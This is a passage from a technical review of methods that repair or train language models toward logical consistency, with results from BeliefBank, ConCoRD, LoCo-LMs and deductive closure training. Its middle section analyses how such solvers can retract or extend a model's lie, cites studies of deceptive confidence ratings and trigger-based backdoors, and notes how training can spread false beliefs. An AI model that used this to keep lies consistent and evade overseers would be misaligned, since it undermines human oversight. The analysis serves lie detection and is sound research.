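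The correction raised Macaw-3B's F1 score on BeliefBank's questions from 0.886 to 0.931, but raised the smaller Macaw-Large's only from 0.909 to 0.914. One of six pairings of a base model with an NLI model did slightly worse with the correction, falling from 0.810 to 0.804.

### Results on BeliefBank's questions

Mitchell and colleagues asked both sizes of Macaw yes-or-no questions about 12,636 facts from BeliefBank, in one batch for each of the dataset's 85 animals and plants. They compared ConCoRD with the raw answers and with a version of the solver that used BeliefBank's own rules, the "gold constraints", instead of the NLI model's estimates.

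| Model | Score | Raw answers | ConCoRD | Gold constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | F1 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| Macaw-Large | Consistency | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.934 |
| Macaw-3B | F1 | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Macaw-3B | Consistency | 0.871 | 0.947 | 0.936 |

ConCoRD cut the violation rate, which is again one minus consistency, from 16.5% to 8.0% for Macaw-Large and from 12.9% to 5.3% for Macaw-3B. The raw scores are well above those in the original BeliefBank test (69.3% for F1 and 72.5% for consistency), so the gains from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

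Mitchell and colleagues were surprised that the estimated relations gave more accurate answers than the handwritten rules. They suggest that estimating relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better than rigidly applying a fixed list. For Macaw-3B, ConCoRD's answers broke fewer of the gold constraints than those from the solver that used them. This is possible because the solver weighs its rules against the base model's confidence, so it can break some of them.

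The converter may have contaminated the test, since its training data included half of the BeliefBank facts used there. The effect was probably small, because the converter learned how to phrase statements and in this experiment always received "yes" as the answer, whatever Macaw had said.

Whether entailments or contradictions worked better depended on the model. Macaw-Large scored 0.892 with contradictions alone and 0.827 with entailments alone, the latter slightly below the score of its raw answers. Macaw-3B did better with entailments alone (0.917) than with contradictions alone (0.865).

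ConCoRD also introduces errors. It changed 1,000 of Macaw-3B's answers, of which 723 went from wrong to right and 277 from right to wrong. An overseer therefore could not conclude that an answer was false just because ConCoRD had changed it.

### Images and added information

Yes-or-no questions give the solver few answers to choose from, so Mitchell and colleagues tested a wider range of answers with ConVQA, a collection of images with groups of related questions, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" Two image models, LXMERT and ViLT, each supplied their two most likely answers to 6,751 questions. The "best possible" column shows the result of always picking the correct answer when it is one of the two.

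| Model | Score | Raw answers | ConCoRD | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | Questions correct | 65.6% | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| LXMERT | Groups fully correct | 36.0% | 40.9% | 57.2% |
| ViLT | Questions correct | 78.4% | 80.4% | 88.2% |
| ViLT | Groups fully correct | 48.9% | 54.8% | 69.0% |

Mitchell and colleagues call the share of fully correct groups "perfect consistency", but it also measures accuracy, since a group of wrong answers that agree with each other doesn't count. ConCoRD achieved about 30% of the possible gain in correctly answered questions for LXMERT and 20% for ViLT.

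The failures came from several parts of the system. In one case the right answer, "sheet", was not among the candidates, so the solver could not have chosen it. In another, the converter wrote a faulty statement and the NLI model missed the relation that would have corrected "background" to "buildings". In a third, the solver changed a correct answer to agree with a wrong one that had high confidence.

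Another experiment used open-ended questions to test test-time editing, which changes a model's answers by supplying new information instead of retraining it. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, each generated four candidate answers to each of 2,713 questions. ConCoRD added one sentence from a source document to the graph, fixed it as true and estimated its relation to each candidate. In one example, the model's top answer for Australia's first capital city was Canberra. The added sentence described Melbourne as the initial capital after the Federation of 1901, and ConCoRD changed the answer to Melbourne.

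The average gain was small. F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 0.207 to 0.225 for the smallest T5, from 0.314 to 0.328 for the middle one and from 0.332 to 0.351 for the largest. Always choosing the best of the four candidates would have given 0.281, 0.393 and 0.423. The conditions were favourable, because the added sentence came from a document known to contain the answer. Mitchell and colleagues think the questions and sentences may have been too complex for NLI models trained on simpler text.

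Across the three kinds of task, between 28% and 29% of ConCoRD's changes made the answer worse.

### Wrong relations

The best NLI model differed from task to task. On BeliefBank's questions, Macaw-3B scored 0.931 with a version of RoBERTa and 0.892 with ALBERT-XXL. On Natural Questions, ALBERT-XXL did slightly better, with 0.351 against 0.344. Mitchell and colleagues found no obvious reason why a particular NLI model suits a particular problem.

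The later system *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar factor graph to check long answers against retrieved documents. It splits an answer into short claims and estimates which documents support or contradict each one. It then calculates the probability that each claim is true, whereas ConCoRD picks a single best combination of answers. These probabilities depend heavily on the estimated relations. In one of the paper's examples, one document supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which gives the claim a 0.32 probability of being true. Adding a third document that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59.

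Marinescu and colleagues tested the system on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had labelled each claim as supported or not. They varied the relation model and the number of comparisons.

| Relation model | F1, each claim against its own documents | F1, each claim against all documents |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (small NLI model) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (large language model) | 0.70 | 0.83 |

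The extra comparisons helped the large model but hurt the small one. With all the documents in the graph, FactReasoner judged about 16 claims per biography as contradicted when it used the small model, compared with 2 when it used Llama. Comparing more pairs adds useful evidence if the relation model is good, but a poor one can produce more false conflicts. To an overseer who uses NLI to look for lies, each false conflict would look like a contradiction by the model under questioning and raise its apparent noise floor.

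Even a perfect NLI model that checks only two statements at a time will miss conflicts that take three or more, such as the one about the heights of Ann, Bo and Cy. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, therefore train a small model to score the whole set at once. They train it on pairs of nearly identical sets, one consistent and one containing a contradiction, to score the contradictory set higher by at least a fixed margin. They report that it detected inconsistent sets much better than GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024.

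### The growing number of pairs

A set of n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the NLI model has to read each pair in both orders to tell entailment from equivalence. BeliefBank has about 149 facts per animal or plant, so a batch of facts about one of them contains about 11,000 pairs. Putting all 12,636 facts into one batch would make about 80 million. The number of pairs also grows with the number of candidate answers per question. With two candidates for each of 30 questions, there are 1,740 pairs of answers to different questions, compared with 435 with one each.

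Even if the NLI model wrongly linked only one pair in a thousand, each batch of 149 facts would contain about 11 false constraints. Raising λ removes some of them, but it also removes some true ones.

The solver is fast, taking less than 4 milliseconds per question on BeliefBank and less than 20 on Natural Questions, although Mitchell and colleagues had to set a time limit for the occasional batch that it could not solve efficiently. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) reports timings of the complete process for Macaw-Large on one graphics processor. ConCoRD took 3,669 seconds to answer BeliefBank's questions, while a copy of Macaw-Large that Calanzone and colleagues had fine-tuned on logical rules took 2,405. The fine-tuning took another 2,124 seconds but is done only once. They also ran ConCoRD's original code on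 its saved model outputs and got 0.91 for both F1 and consistency, close to the published figures.

QXR uses a language model to judge whole groups of claims, which avoids comparing every pair. With a perfect judge, He and colleagues show, the number of calls needed to find a conflict among k claims in a set of n grows with k log n. This matters more for larger sets, since 100 claims already make 4,950 pairs. But QXR gives every claim the same weight when choosing which to delete, whereas ConCoRD uses the base model's confidence to decide which answer to change. As an extension, He and colleagues suggest adding such weights to QXR.

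### Batches, tuning and newer models

ConCoRD's answer to a question can depend on what else is in the batch. In the invented example, the repaired answer is "Kabul" only because the batch also includes a question about Georgia. If the question about Afghanistan came alone, ConCoRD would keep the false answer, Tbilisi, because it has the higher odds. An overseer who sent the same question in two different batches could therefore get two different repaired answers and mistake this for inconsistency in the model, even though the model's raw answer had not changed.

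Choosing β and λ also requires questions with known answers. Mitchell and colleagues used an automated search to find the values that gave the most accurate answers, using 1,072 facts for BeliefBank, 123,746 questions about images and 1,576 questions from Natural Questions. The best settings varied widely. β was 0.753 for Macaw-Large and 0.804 for Macaw-3B on BeliefBank, 0.208 and 0.395 for the two image models, and between 0.072 and 0.112 for the three sizes of T5.

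The lower β is, the more easily the NLI model can overturn the base model's answers. At a β of 0.753, one contradiction with a probability of 0.9 can overturn a yes if the base model's confidence in that answer is below about 68%. At 0.072, the same contradiction can overturn almost any answer, so the NLI model effectively determines the result. Mitchell and colleagues found that performance depends more on β than on λ. They could find a β that worked well for almost any λ, but some values of β didn't work well with any λ. An overseer who wants to check a model on a subject where the truth is unknown has no labelled questions for tuning β and λ, and would have to use values tuned on another subject.

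All of ConCoRD's published experiments use small models from 2022 or earlier. A related test on recent models suggests that repair may now add less. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) gave five models 360 short narratives and asked how every pair of events in a narrative was related in time, for instance whether one came before or overlapped with the other. The constraints between such relations are exact, so they did not need to be estimated. A solver then found the consistent set of relations closest to each model's answers.

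For the four models that produced usable output, the solver changed accuracy on the relations they had answered by at most 2.5 percentage points. For the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the change was less than 0.1 points. That model contradicted itself in only 0.3% of pairs when asked about the same two events in the opposite order, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The solver had few contradictions to work from. It also had only the relation each model named, without a confidence score, so it had no way to determine which of two conflicting answers was weaker. When it changed an answer, it turned a wrong one into a right one between 22% and 55% of the time, depending on the model.

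The repair methods that use newer models also drop the fixed list of candidate answers. In the case-file system of Salla and colleagues, the language model can respond to a conflict by changing its latest answer, keeping that answer but weakening the logical claim drawn from it, or withdrawing an earlier answer. The system tries the first two options before the third, so that a repair disturbs as few earlier answers as possible. ConCoRD could not have supplied "sheet" in the image test because the word was not among its candidates, but a model that writes its own revision can introduce a new answer.

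## What a constraint solver does to a lie

BeliefBank and ConCoRD choose which answers to change by weighing the model's confidence in each one against the rules that connect them. The calculation doesn't include why the model gave an answer, so it treats a lie the same way as an honest error with the same confidence and the same rules. Depending on the numbers, the solver may retract the lie or change truthful answers to fit it. The examples here use invented numbers to analyze the algorithm and do not come from a published experiment.

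### An inspection that never happened

Suppose a model that manages maintenance at a plant falsely asserts "the valve was inspected", with a strength of 0.9. Under two rules, if the valve was inspected, the log has an entry and an inspector was on site. The model truthfully denies that the log has an entry, with a strength of 0.7, and that an inspector was on site, with a strength of 0.6. The penalty for breaking either rule is 0.8. BeliefBank's scaling factor λ is 1, so the penalty for changing an answer equals its strength.

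| Possible repair | Total cost with both rules | Total cost with only the log rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Retract the lie | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change the answer about the log | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Change the answer about the inspector | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Change both truthful answers | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With both rules in place, the smallest repair is to retract the lie. With only the log rule, changing the truthful answer about the log is a smaller repair, so the solver extends the lie. The repaired record contains an inspected valve and a log entry, but no inspector. A person would notice the gap, but the solver has no rule that connects the inspector to the valve.

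This graph is shaped like a star, with the lie in the middle and a rule leading from it to each consequence that the model denies. If the solver keeps the lie, it has two options for each consequence. It can change the truthful answer, which costs that answer's strength a, or leave the rule broken, which costs the rule's penalty c. It takes the cheaper option each time. The solver therefore retracts a lie of strength w when

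w < min(a₁, c₁) + min(a₂, c₂) + … + min(aₙ, cₙ)

With both valve rules, the right-hand side is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, which is more than 0.9. With the log rule alone, it is 0.7. Consequences the overseer never asked about add nothing to the sum.

A weak rule or a high λ can leave the contradiction in place. If the log rule were the only one and the penalty for breaking it were 0.5, the solver would change neither answer. With both rules in the graph, the solver changes nothing once λ exceeds about 1.78. Leaving the answers unchanged may be the best result for an overseer looking for lies, since the overseer can still see the contradiction.

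### Missing rules

Rules can be missing because nobody wrote them down or because an NLI model failed to detect them. Suppose an NLI model has a 50% chance of detecting each of the two valve rules, independently. In a quarter of cases it detects both, and the solver retracts the lie. In another quarter it detects neither, and the solver changes none of the three answers. In the remaining half it detects exactly one, and the solver turns a truthful answer into a second falsehood. With an 80% chance of detecting each rule, the solver would retract the lie in 64% of cases and add a second falsehood in 32%.

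Asking about more consequences makes the solver much more likely to retract the lie. Suppose the model truthfully denies ten consequences, each with a strength of at least 0.6. Any two detected rules are enough to make the solver retract the lie, and an NLI model that misses half of such rules will still find at least two about 99% of the time.

### Which confidence the solver uses

In BeliefBank, an answer's strength can be at most 1. So with λ at 1, two truthful denials outweigh any single lie if their strengths and the penalties for breaking the rules are all above 0.5. ConCoRD's weights are based on log odds and have no upper limit.

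This can reverse the result. If we treat the strengths and penalties in the valve example as probabilities, and give the base model and the NLI model equal weight, the penalty for retracting the lie is now 2.20, while the penalty for changing both truthful answers is 0.85 + 0.41, or about 1.25. ConCoRD would therefore keep the lie and change both truthful answers. If the model's confidence in the lie were 0.99, ConCoRD would retract it only if there were at least six truthful denials, each with a confidence of 0.7.

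ConCoRD's entailment correction makes lies even harder to retract, because marking a statement false then incurs half the penalty of every rule that leads from it. With the original valve penalties, the correction raises the penalty for retracting the lie from 0.9 to 1.7, so the solver would change both truthful answers instead, for a penalty of 1.3.

Models may also have more than one kind of confidence in a lie. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. When models were prompted to give a false answer, the correctness rating fell more than the defense rating. Qwen3-32B's correctness rating fell by 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1 in one set of scenarios. The gap also appeared in several models when the prompt put them under pressure without asking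 for a falsehood.

A solver that used the second rating as its weight might give the valve lie a weight of 0.9 and extend it. If it used the first rating, and that rating were 0.1, the log rule alone would be enough to retract the lie. BeliefBank and ConCoRD instead use the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Asad and colleagues found that a model still gave its finished answer a low rating for correctness when they showed it the answer in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions. A repair system could collect its weights that way.

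An overseer with such a rating may not need the solver to find the lie, because asserting a claim while rating it as probably false is already evidence of lying. In Asad and colleagues' tests, the rating separated deceptive from non-deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt requested falsehoods and 0.89 when it did not. (AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive answer looks more suspicious than a random non-deceptive one.) But the rating worked less well for some models with a backdoor, which answer falsely whenever the prompt contains a trigger such as an informal greeting. These models rated their false answers as likely to be correct, so a solver using those ratings would tend to keep the falsehoods.

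### Lies that support one another

A model that lies about the valve may also lie about the log. The log rule then holds, and only the truthful answer about the inspector still conflicts with the lies. Changing that answer carries a penalty of 0.6, while retracting the lie about the valve carries a penalty of 0.9, so the solver replaces the truthful answer with a false one. If the model lies about the inspector too, its answers break no rule and the solver changes nothing.

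The solver can also change a confident, truthful answer to fit several weak lies. Suppose the model claims that the valve was inspected, that a checklist has an inspector's signature and that an inspector took a pressure reading, each with a strength of only 0.4. All three imply that an inspector was on site, which the model truthfully denies with a strength of 0.9. The three lies have a combined strength of 1.2, so the solver changes the truthful answer rather than retract them. BeliefBank's mistake about the rat and the cat arose in a similar way, without any lying.

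However, each extra lie gives the overseer more to ask about. In the example where the model lies about both the valve and the log, suppose the claim about the log has a strength of 0.7. The overseer now asks whether the log file changed that day and whether the entry has an inspector's name. The model truthfully denies both, each with a strength of 0.7, and the rules linking these answers to the log entry have penalties of 0.8. Retracting both lies carries a total penalty of 1.6, while keeping them and changing all three truthful answers carries a total penalty of 2.0, so the solver retracts both lies. If the overseer had asked only one of these questions, the total penalty for keeping the lies would have been 1.3, and the solver would have extended the story again.

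Newer repair systems have other biases. QXR, which deletes claims instead of reversing them, would remove the lie if two truthful answers contradicted it. If only one did, deleting either claim would be an equally small repair, so QXR might delete the truthful one, but it would not add a false log entry. The case-file system of Salla and colleagues starts with the latest answer, so if the model lied first, the system would begin by revising the truthful answer about the log. The model writes the revision, so a lying model would also have a chance to make its answers consistent with the lie.

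### Raw answers as evidence

The model's raw answers in the original valve example break both applicable constraints, a violation rate of 100%. If the solver retracts the lie, neither constraint applies. If it changes both truthful answers to fit the lie, both constraints apply and hold. The repaired answers contain no contradiction in either case, so an overseer can't use the violation rate after repair to tell whether the model lied. A detector that uses repaired answers would find few contradictions in either honest or lying models' answers, and the detection gap would shrink towards zero. The detector should therefore use the raw answers.

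Database researchers have made a similar argument about contradictory records. Hunter and Konieczny, in *Approaches to Measuring Inconsistent Information*, give the example of a taxpayer who claims six children on one form and none on another. If the tax authority removed the contradiction from its database, it would lose evidence of possible fraud. They also point out that a repaired database can return only "A is true", and not "A seems to be true, but there is a conflict about it".

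An overseer can analyse the conflicts without resolving them. Hunter and Konieczny define a minimal inconsistent subset as a group of statements that can't all be true together but could be if any one of them were removed. If we treat the rules as fixed, the valve example has two such groups. The claim about the valve is in both, and each truthful denial is in only one. This gives the overseer a reason to ask more questions about the valve, but it doesn't prove that the claim is a lie, because an honest error could produce the same pattern.

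The solver's list of changes is also worth keeping, though most entries on it may be honest errors. ConCoRD changed 1,000 of Macaw-3B's 12,636 answers about animals and plants. If one answer in a thousand had been a lie, and ConCoRD had retracted all of those too, the list would have contained about 13 lies among 1,013 entries, or one in 78. A more accurate model would produce a shorter list, but the overseer would still have to separate lies from mistakes by other means.

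When the solver extends a lie, the list of changed answers contains the truthful answer and not the lie. An overseer who treated changed answers as suspected lies would investigate the wrong statement. Recording the rule behind each change would help, because the log rule leads back to the claim about the valve. REFLEX, by contrast, discards any rule that still conflicts with the repaired beliefs after its solver has finished, and explains its answer using the smaller graph. If the solver had kept both the lie and the truthful denial, the broken rule between them would be missing from that explanation.

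### Training on repaired answers

BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX all leave the model's trained parameters unchanged. An overseer who asks the model the same questions again should therefore get much the same raw answers, including the contradictions, as long as the prompt contains no repaired answers. In the version of BeliefBank that combines the solver with reminders, a false "the log has an entry" could enter the prompt for a later question about the entry's date, and the model might then invent a date.

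Training on repaired answers would change the weights, and with them the raw answers. Kassner and colleagues, in their work on REFLEX, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest extending their systems this way. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of training to Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The method prompts the model for statements that a starting statement implies or contradicts, which produces a star like the one in the valve example. It then picks the most probable set of truth values that breaks no rule and fine-tunes the model on the result.

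This worked well on ordinary facts. Accuracy on CREAK rose from 71.7% to 83.5% without any human labels. When given two similar claims, only one of them true, the model accepted both 19.2% of the time, down from 34.4%.

The same method would train the model on the lie about the valve. If the strengths are again probabilities, the set that accepts all three false statements has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.108. The truthful set, which rejects all three, has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.042. The method would choose the false set and fine-tune the model to assert that the inspection happened, that it was logged and that the inspector was present.

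Another experiment by Akyürek and colleagues shows how far such training can spread a falsehood. They taught the model invented facts, for example that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with the sport of pesäpallo. The model combined this with its knowledge that pesäpallo is popular in Finland and generated the statement that Billups was born there. The researchers then asked questions that required combining an invented fact with others. After fine-tuning on ten invented facts alone, the model gave the intended answer to 0.7% of these questions. When the training also included consequences that the model had worked out from the facts and related knowledge, it gave the intended answer to 41.7%. Akyürek and colleagues warn that their method could be used to train models towards false but logically consistent claims.

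If this kind of training made a model treat the inspection as real in every setting, the claim would be a false belief rather than a lie, by the definition used here. The contradictions that might have exposed the original lie would be gone from the raw answers too.

Developers can already train large models on labels that an algorithm has made consistent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that searches for true-or-false labels that the model can predict from one another. When two labels contradict each other, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the combination with the best score. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 comparisons between responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did as well on average as one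 trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

The experiment involved no deliberate lies. The scoring method suggests that the search would often reject an isolated false label, because the other labels would predict it poorly. A group of false labels that followed one pattern could predict each other well, so the search could keep them.

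## Fine-tuning a model on logical constraints

A constraint solver has to run every time someone wants repaired answers, and it leaves the model itself as inconsistent as before. Fine-tuning can instead train the model to break fewer constraints in its raw answers. But when two answers conflict, a training method still needs a way to determine which one should change. Methods differ mainly in how they do this, and the choice affects whether the model becomes more accurate or only more consistent.

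### Turning a rule into a penalty

A model either keeps a rule or breaks it, but training needs a score that improves a little when the answers get a little closer to keeping it. The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, provides one:

semantic loss = −ln(probability that the model's answers satisfy the rule)

The loss is zero if the model's answers are certain to satisfy the rule, and it grows without limit as the probability that they satisfy it approaches zero. Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned language models with this loss and called the results LoCo-LMs, short for logically consistent language models.

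Suppose the rule is "if A, then B", and the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.3. If we treat the two answers as independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of each combination.

| A | B | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | Kept |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | Broken |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | Kept |
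| False | False | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | Kept |

The rule holds with probability 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the loss is −ln 0.37, or 0.99.

A rule about n statements has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, which are too many to list when n is large. Calanzone and colleagues therefore compile each rule into a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the sum. Compiling a BeliefBank rule and computing its loss takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

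### Which answer the loss changes

The model can reduce this loss by lowering A or by raising B. To see which it does, we can measure the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the score behind the probability. Writing a and b for the two probabilities, the loss is −ln(1 − a(1 − b)), and its slopes give

push lowering A = a(1 − a)(1 − b) / 0.37 = 0.063 / 0.37 = 0.17

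push raising B = ab(1 − b) / 0.37 = 0.189 / 0.37 = 0.51

The push raising B is three times as large as the push lowering A, because the model is 90% confident in A but only 70% confident that B is false. In general, the ratio is b/(1 − a), which is above 1 whenever the model is more confident in A than in "not B". If A had a probability of 0.6 and B of 0.1, the ratio would be 0.25, and the push lowering A would be four times as large as the push raising B. Training therefore pushes harder on the answer the model is less confident in, even if that answer is true.

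These probabilities match the invented valve example, where A is the false claim that an inspection took place and B is the claim that a log entry exists, which the model truthfully denies. The semantic loss would therefore mostly train the model to assert B. If the two logits could move independently, training until the rule held with probability 0.95 would lower the probability of A only to about 0.80 and raise that of B to 0.94.

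More rules help less than they do with a solver. Suppose the model also truthfully denies a second consequence of the inspection with the same strength. The two rules now both push the lie down, and by the time each holds with probability 0.95, the inspection has fallen to about 0.47. But both consequences have risen to about 0.9. The model would no longer quite assert the inspection, yet it would confidently assert two false things that would follow from it. That set of answers is consistent, because "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false. (In a real model the logits share parameters, so they would not move this independently.)

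Calanzone and colleagues point out that the plain loss can make a model less factual, because it accepts a true B equally well with a true or a false A. They therefore fix A to its known value. If A is known to be true, the only acceptable combination is that both are true, so the loss raises the probability the model gives to each. If A is known to be false, the loss lowers the probability of A and leaves B alone. The facts then determine which answer changes, but this method requires someone to supply the known value of A.

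### LoCo-LMs against a solver and ordinary fine-tuning

Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large using facts from the 1,072 in BeliefBank that Mitchell and colleagues had used to tune ConCoRD, and tested it on the same 12,636 facts as ConCoRD. They divided the training facts into 796 that can appear in the "if" part of a rule and 276 that appear only in the "then" part. In the main experiment, they trained the model on only the 796 facts and the rules, so it had to infer the rest. For comparison, they trained other copies in the ordinary way on the correct answer to each question separately. They repeated the comparison with random samples drawn from all 1,072 facts.

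| System | Facts used in training | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large, raw answers | None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | None | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The 796 "if" facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| LoCo-LM | The 796 "if" facts | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| LoCo-LM | 5% of all facts | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
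| LoCo-LM | 10% of all facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LoCo-LM | 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the 796 facts, the LoCo-LM cut the violation rate from 17% to 1% and was also more accurate than ConCoRD. The LoCo-LM had an advantage because it was trained on BeliefBank's own general rules, which also determine the consistency score, whereas ConCoRD had to estimate the relations. But when Mitchell and colleagues gave a solver BeliefBank's own rules, it also scored lower than the LoCo-LM, so access to the rules probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Calanzone and colleagues suggest that the training carried over to new animals and plants because they resemble those in the training set.

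Ordinary fine-tuning on the 796 facts taught the model to answer "false" to almost everything, because about 90% of the facts are false. Its consistency was still 0.72. Ordinary fine-tuning caught up with the LoCo-LM once it had examples of both true and false facts. With 10% of the facts it was slightly more accurate and slightly less consistent than the LoCo-LM, and with 75% the two were equally consistent. The rules are most useful when labelled answers are scarce.

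### Training on several kinds of rule

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) extends this work to Llama-2-7B and adds rules about negation. A model satisfies a negation rule if it accepts exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". Calanzone and colleagues trained one copy of the model on negation, one on implications with known facts, and one on both. They also tested reversed implications, such as "if an albatross is not an animal, it is not a bird". The scores are averages over four ways of asking for the answer, such as "true or false" and "yes or no".

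| Model | Accuracy (F1) | Implications | Negation | Reversed implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-7B with step-by-step reasoning | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Trained on negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Trained on implications | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
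| Trained on both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The copy trained on implications got almost every fact right and kept almost every implication, but it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. An overseer who tested it only with implications would measure a noise floor near zero and miss these contradictions. Training on negation alone had the opposite effect, lowering consistency on implications from 0.45 to 0.14. Training on both gave the best average, but somewhat lower accuracy than training on implications alone.

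The wording of the question also had a large effect. The copy trained on implications satisfied 7% of the reversed implications when it had to answer "true" or "false", but 96% when it had to answer "right" or "wrong". The copy trained on both kinds of rule varied much less, from 72% to 91%.

Fine-tuning made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity (lower is better) rose from 52.3 to 62.2 after training on both kinds of rule, but it was 116.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The combined training also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, raising accuracy from 0.45 to 0.73 and consistency on implications from 0.54 to 0.76.

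### What carried over to other facts

Calanzone and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the training carries over to facts the model hasn't seen. For the first, they trained Llama-2-7B on 1,227 rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and asked about 432 narrower categories that should inherit the same properties. Accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and consistency on implications rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Consistency on negation rose from 0.26 to 0.42, which is still poor, and consistency on reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

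The other test applied the models trained on BeliefBank, unchanged, to EntailmentBank, a collection of short scientific arguments. In one of these, the premises are that ice melts and that phase changes do not alter mass, and the conclusion is that the mass of the ice stays the same. The table shows consistency for arguments of increasing depth.

| Model | One step | Three steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
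| Llama-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Trained on implications | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Trained on both | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The 0.98 is not strong evidence that logical consistency transfers, because every statement in this test is true and a model that agreed with everything would score perfectly. In the yes-or-no format, the model trained on implications answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave 78 invalid answers. The original model gave invalid answers to more than half of the questions in that format, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give valid answers. The model trained on both kinds of rule did sometimes answer "no", but it was less consistent than the original model on one-step arguments.

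All of these experiments start with correct rules. Calanzone and colleagues warn that wrong rules can reduce consistency, and that somebody could deliberately train a model on invalid ones to steer its conclusions. Writing the rules also takes expert time. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can translate written descriptions into logical rules for training classifiers, either through the semantic loss or through a layer that blocks forbidden outputs. Strong models often produced rules similar to the experts', though this depended on how detailed the description was. Mistakes in a syntactically valid rule could have little effect on the classifier's predictions. The paper did not test whether this also holds when fine-tuning a language model on thousands of everyday facts.

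### Deductive closure training

Deductive closure training, the method that Akyürek and colleagues used to spread invented facts, needs no list of rules because the model itself writes the implications and contradictions of each starting statement, or seed. (The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from it.) The seed may come from a trusted source or from the model. The method then chooses the most probable consistent set of true and false labels for the statements. Those labelled false can also be used for training, as examples of claims that the model should reject.

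The semantic loss adjusts both sides of a conflict a little at each step, whereas this method selects which side to keep before training starts. If the seed comes from a trusted source, Akyürek and colleagues fix it as true and discard whatever contradicts it. If the model wrote the seed, the seed itself can be discarded.

For the version without outside labels, they prompted Llama-2-7B ten times, asking for ten varied claims each time. Removing duplicates left 93 seeds, which they expanded to 586 statements. They measured accuracy and coherence together on 250 pairs of similar claims from CREAK, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Exactly one claim in each pair is true.

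| Method | Accuracy | Accepted both claims | Judged both correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 63.2% | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Trained on seeds only | 72.2% | 20.4% | 47.6% |
| Seeds and contradictions | 72.0% | 12.0% | 47.6% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 73.0% | 19.2% | 49.6% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the seeds, before the method added any logical relations. Adding contradictions cut the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims from 20.4% to 12.0%, but neither its accuracy nor the number of pairs it judged correctly increased.

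The logical step mattered more on the main CREAK test. The full method reached 83.5% accuracy, but this fell to 77.5% when Akyürek and colleagues trained on the generated statements without first choosing a consistent set. Seeds alone gave 80.0%, so generated statements seem to reduce accuracy unless they are filtered. These differences are uncertain because each figure averages three runs with a spread of about three to five points. Combining twenty labelled CREAK claims with the model's own statements gave 84.9%, compared with 77.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on labelled claims.

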